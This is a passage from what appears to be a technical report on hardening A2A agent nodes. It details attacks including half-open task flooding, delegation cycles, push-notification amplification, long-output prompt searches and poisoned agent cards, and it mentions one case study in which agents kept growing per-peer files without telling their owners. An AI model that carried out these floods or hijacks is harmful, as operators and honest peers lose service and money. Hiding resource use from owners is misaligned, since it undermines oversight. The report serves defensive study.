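# Security of open agent networks: how a node that serves unknown AI peers is flooded or hijacked, and how it can be hardened

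## What an open agent node is and what it puts at risk

An open agent network is one in which any AI agent may contact any other and send it work without prior approval. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step. It reads a request, then either answers at once or calls a tool, such as a search engine or a database, reads the output, and continues until it has a result. A node is a service that runs such an agent and answers requests over the network. Its peers are the other agents that send it requests, and a peer is unknown if the node's operator has no prior arrangement with it.

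The operator of a node that serves only approved partners has a contract with each of them. The operator issued their credentials, can contact them about unusual traffic, and can bill them for heavy use. A partner that misbehaves loses a business relationship. An open node starts without these safeguards, so it has to judge a request from the request itself and whatever it can check at the time. A peer that it blocks may return under a new name with little effort or expense.

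Public services already face a related problem. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and colleagues, 2026) collects 84 potential cases of AI-assisted surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions, and *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) reports unexpected visits by AI agents to government websites.

### One request, from card to result

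The most widely backed standard for work between agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. Its first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats agents as ordinary enterprise applications, as do some of the deployments that the foundation describes. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant, Celia, with agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat accepts requests from phone makers' assistants under a dual-authorisation scheme. An open node uses the same protocol to serve agents with which its operator has no partnership.

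An exchange begins with the agent card, a small public file at a fixed path on the node's domain. It lists the agent's skills, network addresses, optional features and accepted login methods. Ghumare (2026) stresses in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that the card has to be public even where the address that accepts work requires a login, since otherwise no new client could discover the agent. Anyone who knows the domain name can therefore find the node, so leaving it out of directories does little to hide it.

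The card describes the node to the peer, but A2A defines no matching document for the caller, so what the node can verify about a peer depends mostly on the peer's credentials. The peer has to obtain these "out-of-band", meaning outside A2A. An approved partner might do so through a contract and an email, but this is difficult to arrange with an unknown peer. One sample server in Ghumare's guide, a demonstration on a local machine, avoids the problem by running without authentication.

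Next the peer sends a message with one or more parts, each of which can be text, raw bytes, structured data, or a URL that points to a file. The node may answer with a single message. For anything longer, it opens a task, which is a unit of work with its own identifier, and moves the task through a set of states. The table groups the nine states in the A2A specification, and its last column describes what an ordinary implementation would still be holding in each group.

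| State of the task | Meaning | What the node still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The node has acknowledged the task | A record and a place in the queue |
| Working | The agent is processing it | The record, model time, accelerator memory, any tools in use |
| Input required, or authorisation required | The agent cannot go on until it receives more information or a permission | The record, the conversation so far, sometimes an open connection |
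| Completed, failed, cancelled or rejected | The task is over | The record and any results, until the operator deletes them |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown | Depends on the implementation |

A half-open task is one that holds resources while it waits for further input from the peer, and a peer can create many of them. Rejection is useful to a defender because the node may reject a task either on arrival or after it has seen what the work involves.

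By default, the peer's call waits until the task ends or needs something from outside, and the connection stays open until then. The specification is somewhat inconsistent about this, since its description of the send operation calls for an immediate return, while its configuration rules make waiting the default and let the peer turn it off with a flag. Ghumare treats waiting as the default and suspects it is the cause when developers complain that agent calls time out.

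A peer that does not wait for a task to finish can still follow its progress, but this adds to the node's load. The peer can poll, which turns one piece of work into a series of small requests, or open a stream, a lasting connection over which the node sends each update as it happens. A2A allows several streams on one task, and a node that permits this has to send every update to all of them. The task also runs independently of its streams, so a peer can request an hour of work and disconnect while the node keeps working.

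The remaining way is a push notification, in which the peer registers a web address and the node calls it when the task changes state. This lets a stranger choose where the node sends requests, and A2A requires the node to try every registered address at least once. The A2A specification recommends that nodes refuse private network addresses, because a peer could otherwise use the node to reach machines inside the operator's network. A2A also makes detecting duplicate messages optional, so a node that doesn't check for them creates two tasks when the same message is sent twice.

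### Other designs, and how far the threat models reach

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A single node often uses A2A to communicate with its peers and MCP to reach its own tools. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) builds on decentralised identifiers, which let an agent prove its identity with its own cryptographic key instead of an account at a central provider. In direct peer-to-peer designs, such as the one proposed in *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026), agents on phones and laptops delegate work to each other without a central platform coordinating them.

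The peer-to-peer case is the most exposed, because the machine that serves strangers may also hold its owner's files and logged-in accounts. Wang and colleagues contrast it with file sharing, where a downloader can check a file against its hash and a malicious peer mostly wastes bandwidth. Agents exchange actions, which have side effects and can't be verified with a hash, so a malicious peer can extract private data or misuse a tool. Their design gives each task a contract with a scope, a budget and a deadline, and runs it in a sandbox, a restricted environment without access to the rest of the machine. They tested the design in a simulator that modelled peers whose abilities change over time and false entries in the directory of agents. Those are mainly problems for a peer looking for a reliable node, so the simulation offers little evidence on how a node fares when its peers are malicious.

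Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, compared MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora, a protocol in which agents negotiate their own message formats. They identified twelve protocol-level risks and qualitatively rated the likelihood and impact of each during a system's creation, operation and update. Their only experiment measured how often an MCP agent connected to several tool servers ran a tool from the wrong provider. For ANP and Agora, they found no rigorous security assessment in the earlier literature and no testing under attack, and they note that Agora's design assumes cooperative participants. Anyone who chooses ANP for its identity layer is therefore relying on its design, without evidence of how it performs under attack.

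Published threat models for A2A pay close attention to the agent card. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare relays two attacks described by Palo Alto Networks, a security company. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the network address, or can hide instructions in the card's descriptions for the reading agent's model to follow. Both attacks harm the agent that reads the card, so a node is exposed when it passes part of a task to another agent and becomes a caller itself. A signed card stops tampering, as Ghumare explains, but it does not establish whether the organisation behind the signing key is trustworthy, and it does not identify the caller.

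### How a model serves a request

On most nodes, the language model uses the most computing power. It reads and writes text as tokens, which in English average a little less than a word each. To serve a request, the model first processes all the input tokens in parallel, then writes the output one token at a time. Each new token ordinarily takes another pass through the model, so a thousand-token answer needs about a thousand passes in sequence.

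Repeating all the earlier work at every pass would be ruinous. The server therefore stores intermediate results for each token it has already handled, the key-value cache, in the memory of the accelerator (the graphics processor or similar chip that runs the model). For a standard model design, one request occupies

memory = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 stands for the two lists of numbers, a key and a value, that each head stores for every token. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and two bytes per number, dimensions typical of an open model with 70 billion parameters. Each token then takes 327,680 bytes. A request of 8,000 tokens holds 2.6 gigabytes, and one of 128,000 tokens holds 42.

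Suppose the operator has four accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 320 gigabytes in total. The model's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and the remaining 180 can hold 68 requests of 8,000 tokens at once, or 4 requests of 128,000. Real servers use some of this space for other purposes and recover some by compressing the cache or sharing it between requests that begin with the same text, but a few long requests still take up the space of many short ones.

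Servers run requests in batches because each pass has to read the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve every request in the batch. A full batch therefore produces far more text per second than a single request. Once the requests' caches fill the memory, the batch cannot grow, so new requests wait or the server discards one request's cache and recomputes it later. A single peer with a very long request thus takes up space that dozens of others could have used.

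A node cannot predict any of this from a message's length. A peer can request a fifty-page report in one line, and models that reason before answering may write thousands of intermediate tokens that the peer never sees. A short message can also refer to long input, such as a file at a URL or an earlier conversation that the node stores under a context identifier.

The agent's own loop multiplies the work further. Every tool result joins the input for the next call to the model, so the input grows as the task goes on. If the first input has c tokens, each step adds d tokens, and the agent calls the model n times, the model receives

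total input = n × c + d × n(n − 1)/2

tokens over the whole task. With c = 2,000, d = 1,500 and n = 30, that comes to 712,500 tokens. The peer's message may account for 20 of the first 2,000, the rest being the node's own instructions and tool descriptions. Measured against the length of the message, the amplification factor (the cost imposed on the node relative to a stated baseline) is about 35,000. Doubling the number of steps to 60 nearly quadruples the total, to 2.8 million. A server that keeps the cache between steps avoids most of the recomputation, though it then has to hold that memory while the agent waits for its tools.

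### What can run out, and what an attacker can take over

Denial of service means making a node unavailable to others by using up something it needs. On an agent node, five things can run out:

- Connections. Every waiting call and every stream occupies one, and servers and operating systems limit how many they keep open.
- Task slots. A node can track and schedule only so many tasks at once, and a half-open task may keep its slot while nothing happens.
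- Model time. All requests share the same passes through the model, so heavy work from one peer slows the answers to everyone else.
- Accelerator memory. The key-value caches fill it, and long inputs fill it fastest.
- Money. Running the model costs electricity and hardware, or a fee per token if the operator rents the model from a provider.

Which of these fails first depends on where the model runs. An operator with its own accelerators sees queues lengthen and answers slow down. An operator who rents the model leaves memory to the provider but has a quota and a bill. The node may keep answering normally while the bill grows. A denial-of-wallet attack makes the victim pay for computing instead of, or before, stopping the service, so ordinary uptime monitoring will miss it.

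Hijacking means making a node use its computing power, permissions or credentials for purposes its operator did not allow. Permissions are what the agent may do, such as reading a customer database or sending email. Credentials are the secrets that prove those permissions. A stolen credential is usually worse than a single misuse because it works from any machine until someone revokes it. Computing power is the easiest of the three to take. A peer may ask a travel-booking node to write software, and if the node complies, the operator pays for the work. Attackers often gain use of permissions and credentials through prompt injection, which is text supplied as data that a model treats as an instruction.

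In A2A, a node that lacks a permission partway through a task can put the task in the authorisation-required state and ask the caller to arrange the permission. Ghumare warns that if the credential is passed back through a chain of agents, every agent in the chain can read it. Entering this state does not itself grant the permission, and a credential obtained for one interruption does not automatically cover later messages on the same task.

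### Four attackers

Attacks on a node differ more in who sends the request than in technique, and a defence that is strong against one sender can be useless against another. Four types of attacker account for most cases.

- The anonymous peer is a single party with no verified identity. It can read the agent card and send whatever the node accepts from strangers. The node can tell it from other callers only by weak signs such as its network address.
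- The Sybil attacker is one party posing as many separate peers. If the node allows each peer ten requests a minute, a hundred false identities get a thousand, and none of them breaks the rule.
- The hostile member is a peer that the node has admitted and that then turns against it. It holds valid credentials, perhaps with generous limits earned by good behaviour. Authentication reveals who did the damage and allows the operator to revoke access, usually after the fact.
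- The compromised peer belongs to an honest operator but obeys an attacker, who has stolen its credentials or steered its model by prompt injection. Its hostile requests arrive among legitimate ones, and blocking it punishes somebody who may not know that anything is wrong.

Any of this damage can happen without malice. An honest peer with a faulty retry loop can send much the same traffic as a hostile one, and the node has to withstand both.

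### What A2A 1.0 requires and what it only recommends

The A2A specification uses capitalised keywords whose meanings come from an older internet standard. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks something optional. The table sorts the rules most relevant to an open node.

| Matter | Required (MUST) | Recommended (SHOULD) | Optional (MAY) |
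|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Authenticate each request as the agent card declares; check authorisation on every operation; show callers only the tasks they may see | Log failed logins; provide a way to revoke credentials | Sign the agent card |
| Traffic | Encrypt it in production | Limit the rate of all operations; return an error when a peer exceeds the limit | Set different limits for different operations or classes of user |
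| Content | Validate all input parameters | Limit message size, file size and the complexity of requests | Detect duplicate messages |
| Push notifications | Attempt delivery at least once, with the agreed credentials | Refuse private addresses; time out after 10 to 30 seconds | Give up after repeated failures |
| Stored work and oversight | Keep a push registration until the task completes or someone deletes it | Watch for rapid task creation and excessive cancellations | Expire old conversations |

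Like its release candidate, version 1.0 of the A2A specification recommends rate limits but doesn't require them: "Agents SHOULD implement rate limiting on all operations". It doesn't specify what the limits should be. The rules on who may see what are mostly requirements, while nearly everything that protects a node from exhaustion is a recommendation. A node can therefore conform fully to A2A 1.0 without limiting the work it accepts.

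There is a case for leaving limits out of the protocol. A sensible limit for a node that looks up train times would be far too strict for one that writes research reports, and a protocol committee cannot know either operator's hardware or budget. The omission does little harm between approved partners, since a contract can set the limits. An open network has no such contract, so an operator who deploys a sample server unchanged may have no limits at all.

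The authentication rule only requires a node to enforce what its agent card declares, and a card can declare no authentication, as the one in Ghumare's JavaScript sample does. Ghumare points out that A2A leaves payment to separate protocols, so an operator who wants to charge unknown peers for the work they request also has to add a payment protocol.

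## Flooding with many requests and unfinished tasks

Since A2A leaves limits to the operator, the simplest way to stop an unprotected node is to send it more work than it can handle. The requests can be valid and ordinary, as long as they take little effort to send and make the node hold a resource for a while.

### Floods of ordinary requests

Before a node can read a request, it has to accept a connection and set up encryption, which uses memory and a little processor time. On most websites the connection is free again within seconds, but an A2A call by default keeps it open until the task finishes. A peer that sends one request a second to an agent that needs three minutes per task therefore keeps 180 connections open. A proxy in front of the node can limit the number of connections from each network address and drop peers that connect and then send nothing.

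Cutting off long calls is more awkward. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* requires the node to keep the call open unless the peer opts out, and if the operator cuts it off anyway, the peer never learns the task's identifier. This is less serious in version 1.0, which, as Ghumare explains, added an operation that lists a client's own tasks. The node must know who the client is to list its tasks, so the operation doesn't help a peer that never logged in.

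Attackers can also flood a node with requests for its agent card, which has to be public. The card is a small file that rarely changes, so a cache or content delivery network can serve it without involving the agent. The attack is mainly a problem for nodes that assemble or sign the card again for each request. An operator can avoid this by signing the card only when it changes.

Task submissions use more of a node's resources, since each one usually leads to at least one call to the model. Ghumare notes that the default task store in the A2A software kits keeps everything in memory, which is fine for a sample but not for anything customers use. A flood of submissions to a node with this store can exhaust its memory and crash it, erasing honest peers' tasks along with the attacker's. Tasks kept in a database survive the restart, but the database also fills up if nobody deletes old records.

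A peer can make a node send the same updates many times by opening many streams on one task. If it opens 100 streams on a task that produces 500 updates, the node sends 50,000 messages. A2A doesn't require a node to serve more than one stream per task, so an operator can refuse any more and still conform to the protocol. Capping the number of streams per peer also helps, provided the node checks who is connecting. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found fundamental failures of authentication and authorisation in the public implementation of CORAL, another agent protocol, at the gateway that handles streams.

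General rate limits deal with most of these floods, but they work less well against an attacker who sends few requests and leaves each one unfinished.

### How unfinished tasks fill a node

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, a security benchmark for A2A systems, describe an attack that they call half-open task flooding. It runs as follows:

1. The peer sends a reasonable but incomplete request, such as a hotel search without dates.
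2. The node opens a task, and the model finds that it needs more information.
3. The node puts the task in the input-required state and asks the peer for the missing detail.
4. The peer never answers. It sends another incomplete request instead.
5. The waiting tasks accumulate until they reach the node's limit on simultaneous tasks, and the node turns everyone else away.

The closest precedent is the SYN flood, an attack on TCP, the protocol beneath most internet connections. A client opens a connection by sending a SYN packet. The server records the attempt, replies, and waits for a final acknowledgement. In a SYN flood, the attacker never sends the acknowledgement, and records of unfinished connections fill the server's table until nobody else can connect.

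An A2A node knows the address and any credentials behind each half-open task, which gives it one advantage over a server under a SYN flood. A SYN flooder can forge its source address because it doesn't need to receive the reply, whereas an A2A peer has to complete a real connection before it can submit a task. But an unfinished task uses more resources than an unfinished TCP connection. The server only keeps a small record of the connection, while the node has usually called the model before the waiting even starts. A server can also give up on TCP clients early because they answer almost at once, but an A2A node has to allow more time because an honest peer may need to ask a person.

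Which resources a half-open task ties up depends on the implementation. According to A2A Protocol's *Streaming and Asynchronous Operations for Long-Running Tasks*, the node closes a task's stream when the task starts waiting for input. This should free the connection, but the conversation stays in storage. The attack can stop only nodes that count waiting tasks towards their limit on simultaneous work, because each waiting task on those nodes still occupies a slot.

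A result from queueing theory, Little's law, gives the rate that an attacker needs. Suppose tasks arrive at a rate λ and each holds a slot for a time W. Over a long period T, the node accepts λT tasks, which together use λTW of slot time. Dividing by T gives the average number of occupied slots:

L = λ × W

A node with 200 slots and a ten-minute timeout fills up if it receives 20 requests a minute (200 / 10) and they all stay unfinished. That is one short message every three seconds, which many ordinary rate limits would allow.

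| Time a half-open task holds its slot | Accepted requests that fill 200 slots |
|---|---|
| No limit | Any steady rate; one a minute takes 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.3 a minute |
| 10 minutes | 20 a minute |
| 1 minute | 200 a minute |
| 10 seconds | 1,200 a minute |

The law applies only to tasks the node accepts. Once the node is full, slots come free only as old tasks expire, about 20 times a minute in the ten-minute case, and an honest peer gets a slot if its request arrives first. To take nearly all the free slots, an attacker has to send considerably more than 20 requests a minute. If the node restarts the timer whenever the peer replies, however, the attacker can keep every slot occupied by sending a useless answer to each question just before the deadline, which takes about 20 messages a minute for 200 tasks.

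The first row of the table matters because A2A doesn't require a timeout for interrupted tasks. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn the text of A2A 1.0 into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for attacks that would work even if everyone followed every requirement and recommendation and switched on every optional safeguard. Expert review confirmed 11 of the 15 distinct candidates. Three of the 11 affect availability, including the missing timeout. The recommended rate limits don't fix this, because without a timeout unfinished tasks still accumulate until the node is full, only more slowly. *A2ABreak* checked three of its other findings with separate formal models, but the evidence for the availability findings is limited to the search and the expert review.

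Some state never expires, so its holding time in Little's law is infinite. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester who did not own the agents asked two of them to remember all their conversations with her. Each agent started a file for her that grew with every exchange, and neither told its owner about the storage it was using. She also sent emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after ten. A task timeout would not have helped, because the agents stored this material outside any task. Memory files and attachments therefore need their own quota for each peer.

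### Limiting what a half-open task can hold

Shortening the timeout is the most direct defence. If it drops from ten minutes to one, an attacker must open tasks ten times as fast to keep the slots full, but honest peers who need to consult someone may also run out of time. A node can avoid much of this conflict with two timers. After a minute it frees the slot and keeps only a stored record of the task, and after a day, say, it deletes the record. If the peer answers in between, the task goes back into the queue. Both timers should run from a fixed point, or the node should limit how many times it asks for input on a task, so that useless replies can't extend the task indefinitely.

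A cap on half-open tasks per peer works even if the timeout has to be long. With a cap of five, an attacker needs 40 identities to fill all 200 slots. Li and colleagues recommend such quotas for each authenticated caller. Where attackers can easily create new identities, the operator also needs a cap on all unknown peers together. If their half-open tasks may occupy at most 100 slots, a flood that fills those slots stops other unknown peers from leaving tasks unfinished, but complete requests and requests from known partners still get through.

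The node can also avoid creating a waiting task. A2A lets it ask for clarification in a plain message before it opens a task, or reject an incomplete request and list what is missing. The peer then sends the whole request again. This suits simple services, such as a hotel search with four required fields. A fixed check of those fields can also replace the model call. This approach is less useful when the agent discovers only after twenty minutes of work that it needs a decision.

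SYN cookies, a technique from TCP, can help with those longer tasks. The server stores nothing when the first packet arrives. It computes a short code from the connection's details and a secret key, and sends the code as the sequence number of its reply. An honest client returns the number in its acknowledgement, and the server recomputes the code to check it before setting aside memory. If an attacker never acknowledges, the server has only had to send one reply.

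MCP, the protocol between agents and their tools, adopted a similar arrangement in July 2026. Under the earlier version, a server that needed input sent its own request to the client while the original call remained active (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). Now the server ends the call with a reply that lists what it still needs and includes a block of state for the client to send back unchanged (Model Context Protocol, *Multi-round-trip requests*). Roth and McCaffrey (2026) proposed the change in *Multi Round-Trip Requests* so that servers wouldn't need shared storage and would cost less to run, and resistance to flooding is a side effect.

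State that a server gives to an unknown client is untrusted input when it comes back, so the server has to check it. Model Context Protocol's helper function `createRequestStateCodec()` signs the state with a secret key, adds an expiry time and can bind the state to a particular caller. Developers have to switch it on, because the software development kit doesn't protect the state by default. The function doesn't encrypt the state, so the client can read it.

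A2A has no equivalent field, so an operator would have to define an extension and find peers that support it. Even with that support, signed state doesn't recover the model time the node has already spent. A peer can return the same valid state many times before it expires, and each copy may start new work unless the node records which ones it has accepted. An agent that holds a booking or a database lock also can't store it in a message.

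### Tasks that circle between agents

Unlike a half-open task, which leaves the node waiting, a cycle of requests between agents can keep it working. Suppose an agent that finds flights needs the hotel's location, and an agent that finds hotels needs the arrival time. A peer can ask them to keep refining each choice in light of the other until the result is perfect. Each step is legitimate, and the request sets no stopping point. A cycle can also deadlock if every agent in it waits for the next one, which Lotfi and colleagues list as another availability gap in A2A 1.0.

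A member of the network can create a cycle deliberately. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou et al., 2026) examines systems in which each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to another agent of its choice. In its livelock attack, a malicious agent repeatedly gives work to an honest one with instructions to send the result back. The paper also tests three other availability attacks: sending every task to the least capable agent, padding the task with useless text, and declaring the malicious agent to be the coordinator through which all work must pass. Across all four attacks, token use rose by up to 7.7 times and running time by up to 3.2 times, though the livelock alone may have added less. A skilled attacker would let the task finish with a correct answer, so the user would have little reason to suspect anything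 beyond a slow and expensive network.

The standard remedy is a hop limit, as in internet routing, where each router reduces a number in the packet by one and discards the packet when the number reaches zero. Limiting hops reduces token use more than proportionally, because the input grows at each hop, as it does at each step of a single agent's loop. With the same figures as for that loop (2,000 tokens at first and 1,500 more each time), stopping after 8 hops instead of 30 cuts the total from 712,500 tokens to 58,000.

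A2A has no field for the length of a delegation chain, and each agent knows only its immediate caller. Agents could pass a counter in their message metadata, but a malicious agent can reset it. Laws and colleagues use signatures to make such a reset harder. The user signs the original task with an identifier, a deadline and a list of permitted agents. Each agent then adds a numbered, signed step that contains a hash of the previous one. The next agent checks the deadline and the step number, and refuses any step it has already accepted for that task.

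The record of accepted steps stops replays but not a livelock, since each round has a new step number. The deadline eventually ends a livelock, but a maximum step number would end it sooner and would be easy to add because the number is already there and signed. The design also has an auditor, a language model that examines the complete record afterwards and identifies the culprit. It identified 98% of attacks in tests where the researchers had told it that an attack had taken place, so the figure doesn't measure false alarms on honest traffic. The scheme also doesn't fit an open network as it stands, because it needs a public directory of every agent's key and assumes that malicious agents don't cooperate.

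A node can detect a cycle directly if agents pass on an identifier for the original task, which lets the node count how often it has seen that task. Useful work often returns to the same agent, so the node can allow a few returns and check whether anything changed between them. If the hotel list on the third visit matches the one on the second, the node should return its best answer or an explicit failure. If an attacker removes the identifier, each visit looks like a new task, and only the node's limits on the immediate caller still apply.

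### What A2ASecBench found

Li and colleagues tested both half-open flooding and cycles on a running system they built from the official A2A samples. A host agent received the user's request and passed work to three remote agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. They adapted the system to travel, healthcare and finance by changing the agents' instructions, tools and cards, and had a language model write 100 test cases for each attack in each domain.

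A flood counted as successful if it caused a denial of service, shown by a timeout. Formally, the number of tasks waiting for input had to reach a capacity threshold. Against cycles, the system counted as secure only if it broke the loop and returned a final result. Both attacks succeeded in every trial in all three domains.

They then put NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filter for language model inputs and outputs, in front of the system. They also rebuilt the attacks for ANP and for LangGraph, a framework for multi-agent applications.

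| Attack | A2A samples | A2A samples with NeMo Guardrails | ANP | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-open task flooding | 100% | 91% travel, 85% healthcare, 90% finance | 100% | Not applicable |
| Cycles | 100% | 66% travel, 73% healthcare, 70% finance | 100% | 100% |

The ANP column fills part of a gap, since Anbiaee and colleagues had found no earlier tests of that protocol under attack. Half-open flooding didn't apply to LangGraph because its agents don't expose an intermediate state in which a task waits for input. This suggests that the weakness comes from exposing such a state to strangers.

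The guardrail performed poorly because it sat between the user and the front end, where it could examine the text of requests but not the state of the tasks behind them. An incomplete hotel search looks harmless, and on its own it is. A request for endless refinement is easier to recognise, which may be why the guardrail stopped about 30% of the cycles but only about 11% of the floods. A counter of half-open tasks per peer is better suited to the problem because it doesn't depend on the text. Newer models are also unlikely to help much against half-open flooding, because a good agent should ask for a missing date.

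The 100% comes from samples that show developers how the protocol works. Nobody tuned them to survive an attack, so the figure isn't a failure rate for production nodes. A commercial host may add protections. AWS, for example, isolates sessions on its service for A2A servers and sets authentication requirements, which let an operator apply a cap to each identity. The paper also doesn't state the capacity threshold or the rate at which requests arrived, so an operator can't use its result to estimate how large a flood a particular node would withstand. Its criterion for cycles is also stricter than an operator's would be. A node that stops a loop at its hop limit and reports a failure has protected itself, but the user still has no final result.

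The experiment does show that neither the protocol nor its reference code stops these attacks, which can be carried out with ordinary requests. A developer who builds on the sample code has to add the limits. The operator can then use the node's number of slots and timeout lengths to estimate its resistance to half-open tasks.

### Notifications aimed at a third party

Push notifications let a peer direct the node's traffic at a third party. The peer registers a victim's web address in place of its own and starts tasks, and the node sends the updates to the victim. The victim sees requests from the node's address and may well block or report the node. The A2A documentation page *Streaming & Asynchronous Operations in A2A* has warned since 2025 that malicious clients could use servers this way to amplify distributed denial-of-service attacks.

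The amplification depends on how many addresses a task may have and how often the node sends updates. Suppose a node accepts 20 registrations per task, all of which can point to the same victim, and sends 10 updates to each. The peer makes 21 requests and the victim receives 200, an amplification factor of about 10. If the victim starts to fail and the node tries each delivery three times, the victim can receive 600 requests, a factor of nearly 29. The factor may be even larger in bytes, since a notification can contain the whole task with its results.

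An address that doesn't respond can also delay the node's other notifications. a2akit, a small framework for A2A servers, by default makes up to 3 delivery attempts of 10 seconds each and runs at most 50 deliveries at once. Ignoring the pauses between attempts, each notification to a dead address occupies a delivery slot for 30 seconds. By Little's law, 100 such notifications a minute keep all 50 slots busy and delay everyone else's updates.

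Refusing private network addresses does not protect a victim on the public internet. Lotfi and colleagues identify the unverified address as the remaining availability gap in version 1.0. The documentation's remedy is to confirm the address before using it. The node sends a single small request with a random value, and the receiving service has to return the value or otherwise confirm that it expects notifications. A victim that never asked for notifications will normally not reply correctly, so the node sends nothing more.

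The node should require the reply to this check to be in a specific format, because a public page that repeats whatever appears in its address could return the value by accident. Peers could also use the confirmation requests to flood a host, so the node should send only a few to any one host, however many peers ask. Once an address has passed, the node can keep traffic down by limiting registrations per task and stopping after repeated failures. An operator who doesn't need push notifications can declare them unsupported in the agent card. The node must then refuse every registration, and peers can poll for their results.

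## Overloading a node with a few expensive requests

Limits on requests and open tasks count every request equally, although some requests to a model take far more computation than others. A peer that sends only ten messages a minute can overload a node if each message makes the model write for several minutes or makes the agent call the model dozens of times.

### Why one request can cost thousands of times another

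A long answer costs more in two ways. Besides taking more passes through the model, it keeps its key-value cache in accelerator memory for longer, and the cache grows all the while. If a request starts with p tokens and the server writes n more at a speed of r tokens per second, then its use of memory over time is roughly

memory-time = (p + n/2) × n / r

measured in token-seconds, much as person-hours combine workers and time. For a 20-token prompt, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 100 times as many passes as one of 100 tokens but about 7,000 times as much memory-time. If the node adds 2,000 tokens of its own instructions to both requests, the ratio falls to about 340, because even the short request now holds a fair amount of memory.

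An agent repeats this work every time it calls the model. Each call can also start a download, a search, or a second model that checks the first one's next action, and a peer can try to increase the work involved in any of these.

An amplification factor expresses such differences as one number, but that number can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the baseline. For the agent that read 712,500 tokens over 30 calls, the factor was about 35,000 relative to the length of the peer's message and 356 relative to the 2,000 tokens of the first call. It was 1 relative to an ordinary 30-call task of the same kind, because nothing about the agent's task was unusual.

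Published factors also measure different things. *Crabs* (2025), for example, reports a more than 250-fold increase in response latency, which depends on the server's hardware and load as well as on the attack. An operator planning capacity mostly needs to know how much more of the node's resources an attack request uses than a normal one. Comparing the resources used with what the attacker spends is more useful for judging whether anyone would bother to attack.

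### Prompts that draw out very long answers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, looked for short prompts that make a model write for as long as its server allows. Their attacker has no access to the model's internals and can only send text and measure the length of the reply. The search works as follows:

1. The attacker picks a list of 20 numbers and expands it, using a fixed random matrix, into the numerical form in which models represent a 20-token prompt.
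2. A public model's vocabulary supplies the real tokens closest to that representation.
3. The attacker sends the resulting prompt to the target and records how long the answer is.
4. An evolutionary algorithm moves the next batch of lists towards those that produced the longest answers, and the loop repeats.

The search needs few paid queries because it adjusts just 20 numbers, while a full description of the prompt would take tens of thousands. On four of the eight models tested, it found a prompt that made the model produce more than 4,000 tokens after using 10,000 output tokens. On the other four, it needed up to 100,000. At mid-2025 prices, the search cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1, 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 cents for an OpenAI model.

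The team measured the damage on its own servers and sent commercial services only a limited number of trial queries. One server ran an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. The team sent it ten prepared prompts a minute, a rate that many providers permit. Each of the first 40 prompts added around four minutes of computation. After about 80 prompts, or eight minutes, memory use on the busiest card had risen from under 4 gigabytes to 8, close to the card's practical limit, and many requests failed or timed out. The server then stayed partly responsive but very slow, and its memory kept filling until the next crash.

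Li, Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack with lower caps on answer length. The middle column of the table shows the most output the attack could cause each minute, calculated as the cap times ten prompts.

| Cap per answer | Maximum demand from the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 tokens | 5,461 tokens per second | Memory exhausted after about 80 prompts |
| 1,024 tokens | 171 tokens per second | Almost the same as with the highest cap |
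| 256 tokens | 43 tokens per second | Marked slowdown |
| 128 tokens | 21 tokens per second | Stable |

They conclude that a cap low enough to work would ruin the service, since 128 tokens is about a paragraph. That is fair for this server, but the figure of 128 results more from its four old graphics cards and general-purpose software library than from a limitation of caps in general. On a server that writes 4,000 tokens per second, ten prompts a minute would use all the output only if the replies averaged 24,000 tokens each. If ten identities each sent prompts at that rate, however, replies averaging 2,400 tokens would be enough, so faster hardware gives less protection on a network where identities are easy to create.

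A node can also run out of memory before it reaches the limit of its processing speed. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, with 180 gigabytes left for caches, has room for only 16 answers of 32,768 tokens at once. The team also attacked a model of that size on eight Ascend 910B accelerators with 64 gigabytes each, again at ten prompts a minute. The service collapsed after only a few dozen prompts when it used a filter that cut off repetitive output, but it stayed available when a scheduler made long answers take turns.

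The prompts transferred poorly between most models. Prompts found for the 8B model drew fewer than 800 tokens from other members of the Llama family and did little better on unrelated models such as Gemini 2.0. They worked much better on models fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek data, where answers often passed 4,096 tokens. An operator who serves a popular open-weight model therefore has less protection than one with a private model, because an attacker can search for prompts on a copy of the model before contacting the node. The node's own instructions would change the input, which may weaken prompts found that way.

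An attacker may not need a search. Chen, Li and colleagues report in *NaturalSloth* that ordinary-looking instructions for impractical, pointless tasks trigger excessive output, but in ThinkTrap's comparison, 20 difficult open-ended questions drew long answers from only some models. Many open nodes exist to do long tasks for strangers, and such a node may be unable to tell a malicious request for an enormous report from a legitimate one until it has written much of the report.

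### How old results keep adding to the bill

A cap on each answer does not limit what an agent reads. The model rereads the whole history of the task at every call, so the growth formula for an agent's loop applies here too. With a starting prompt of P tokens, N calls and tool results of T tokens each, it gives

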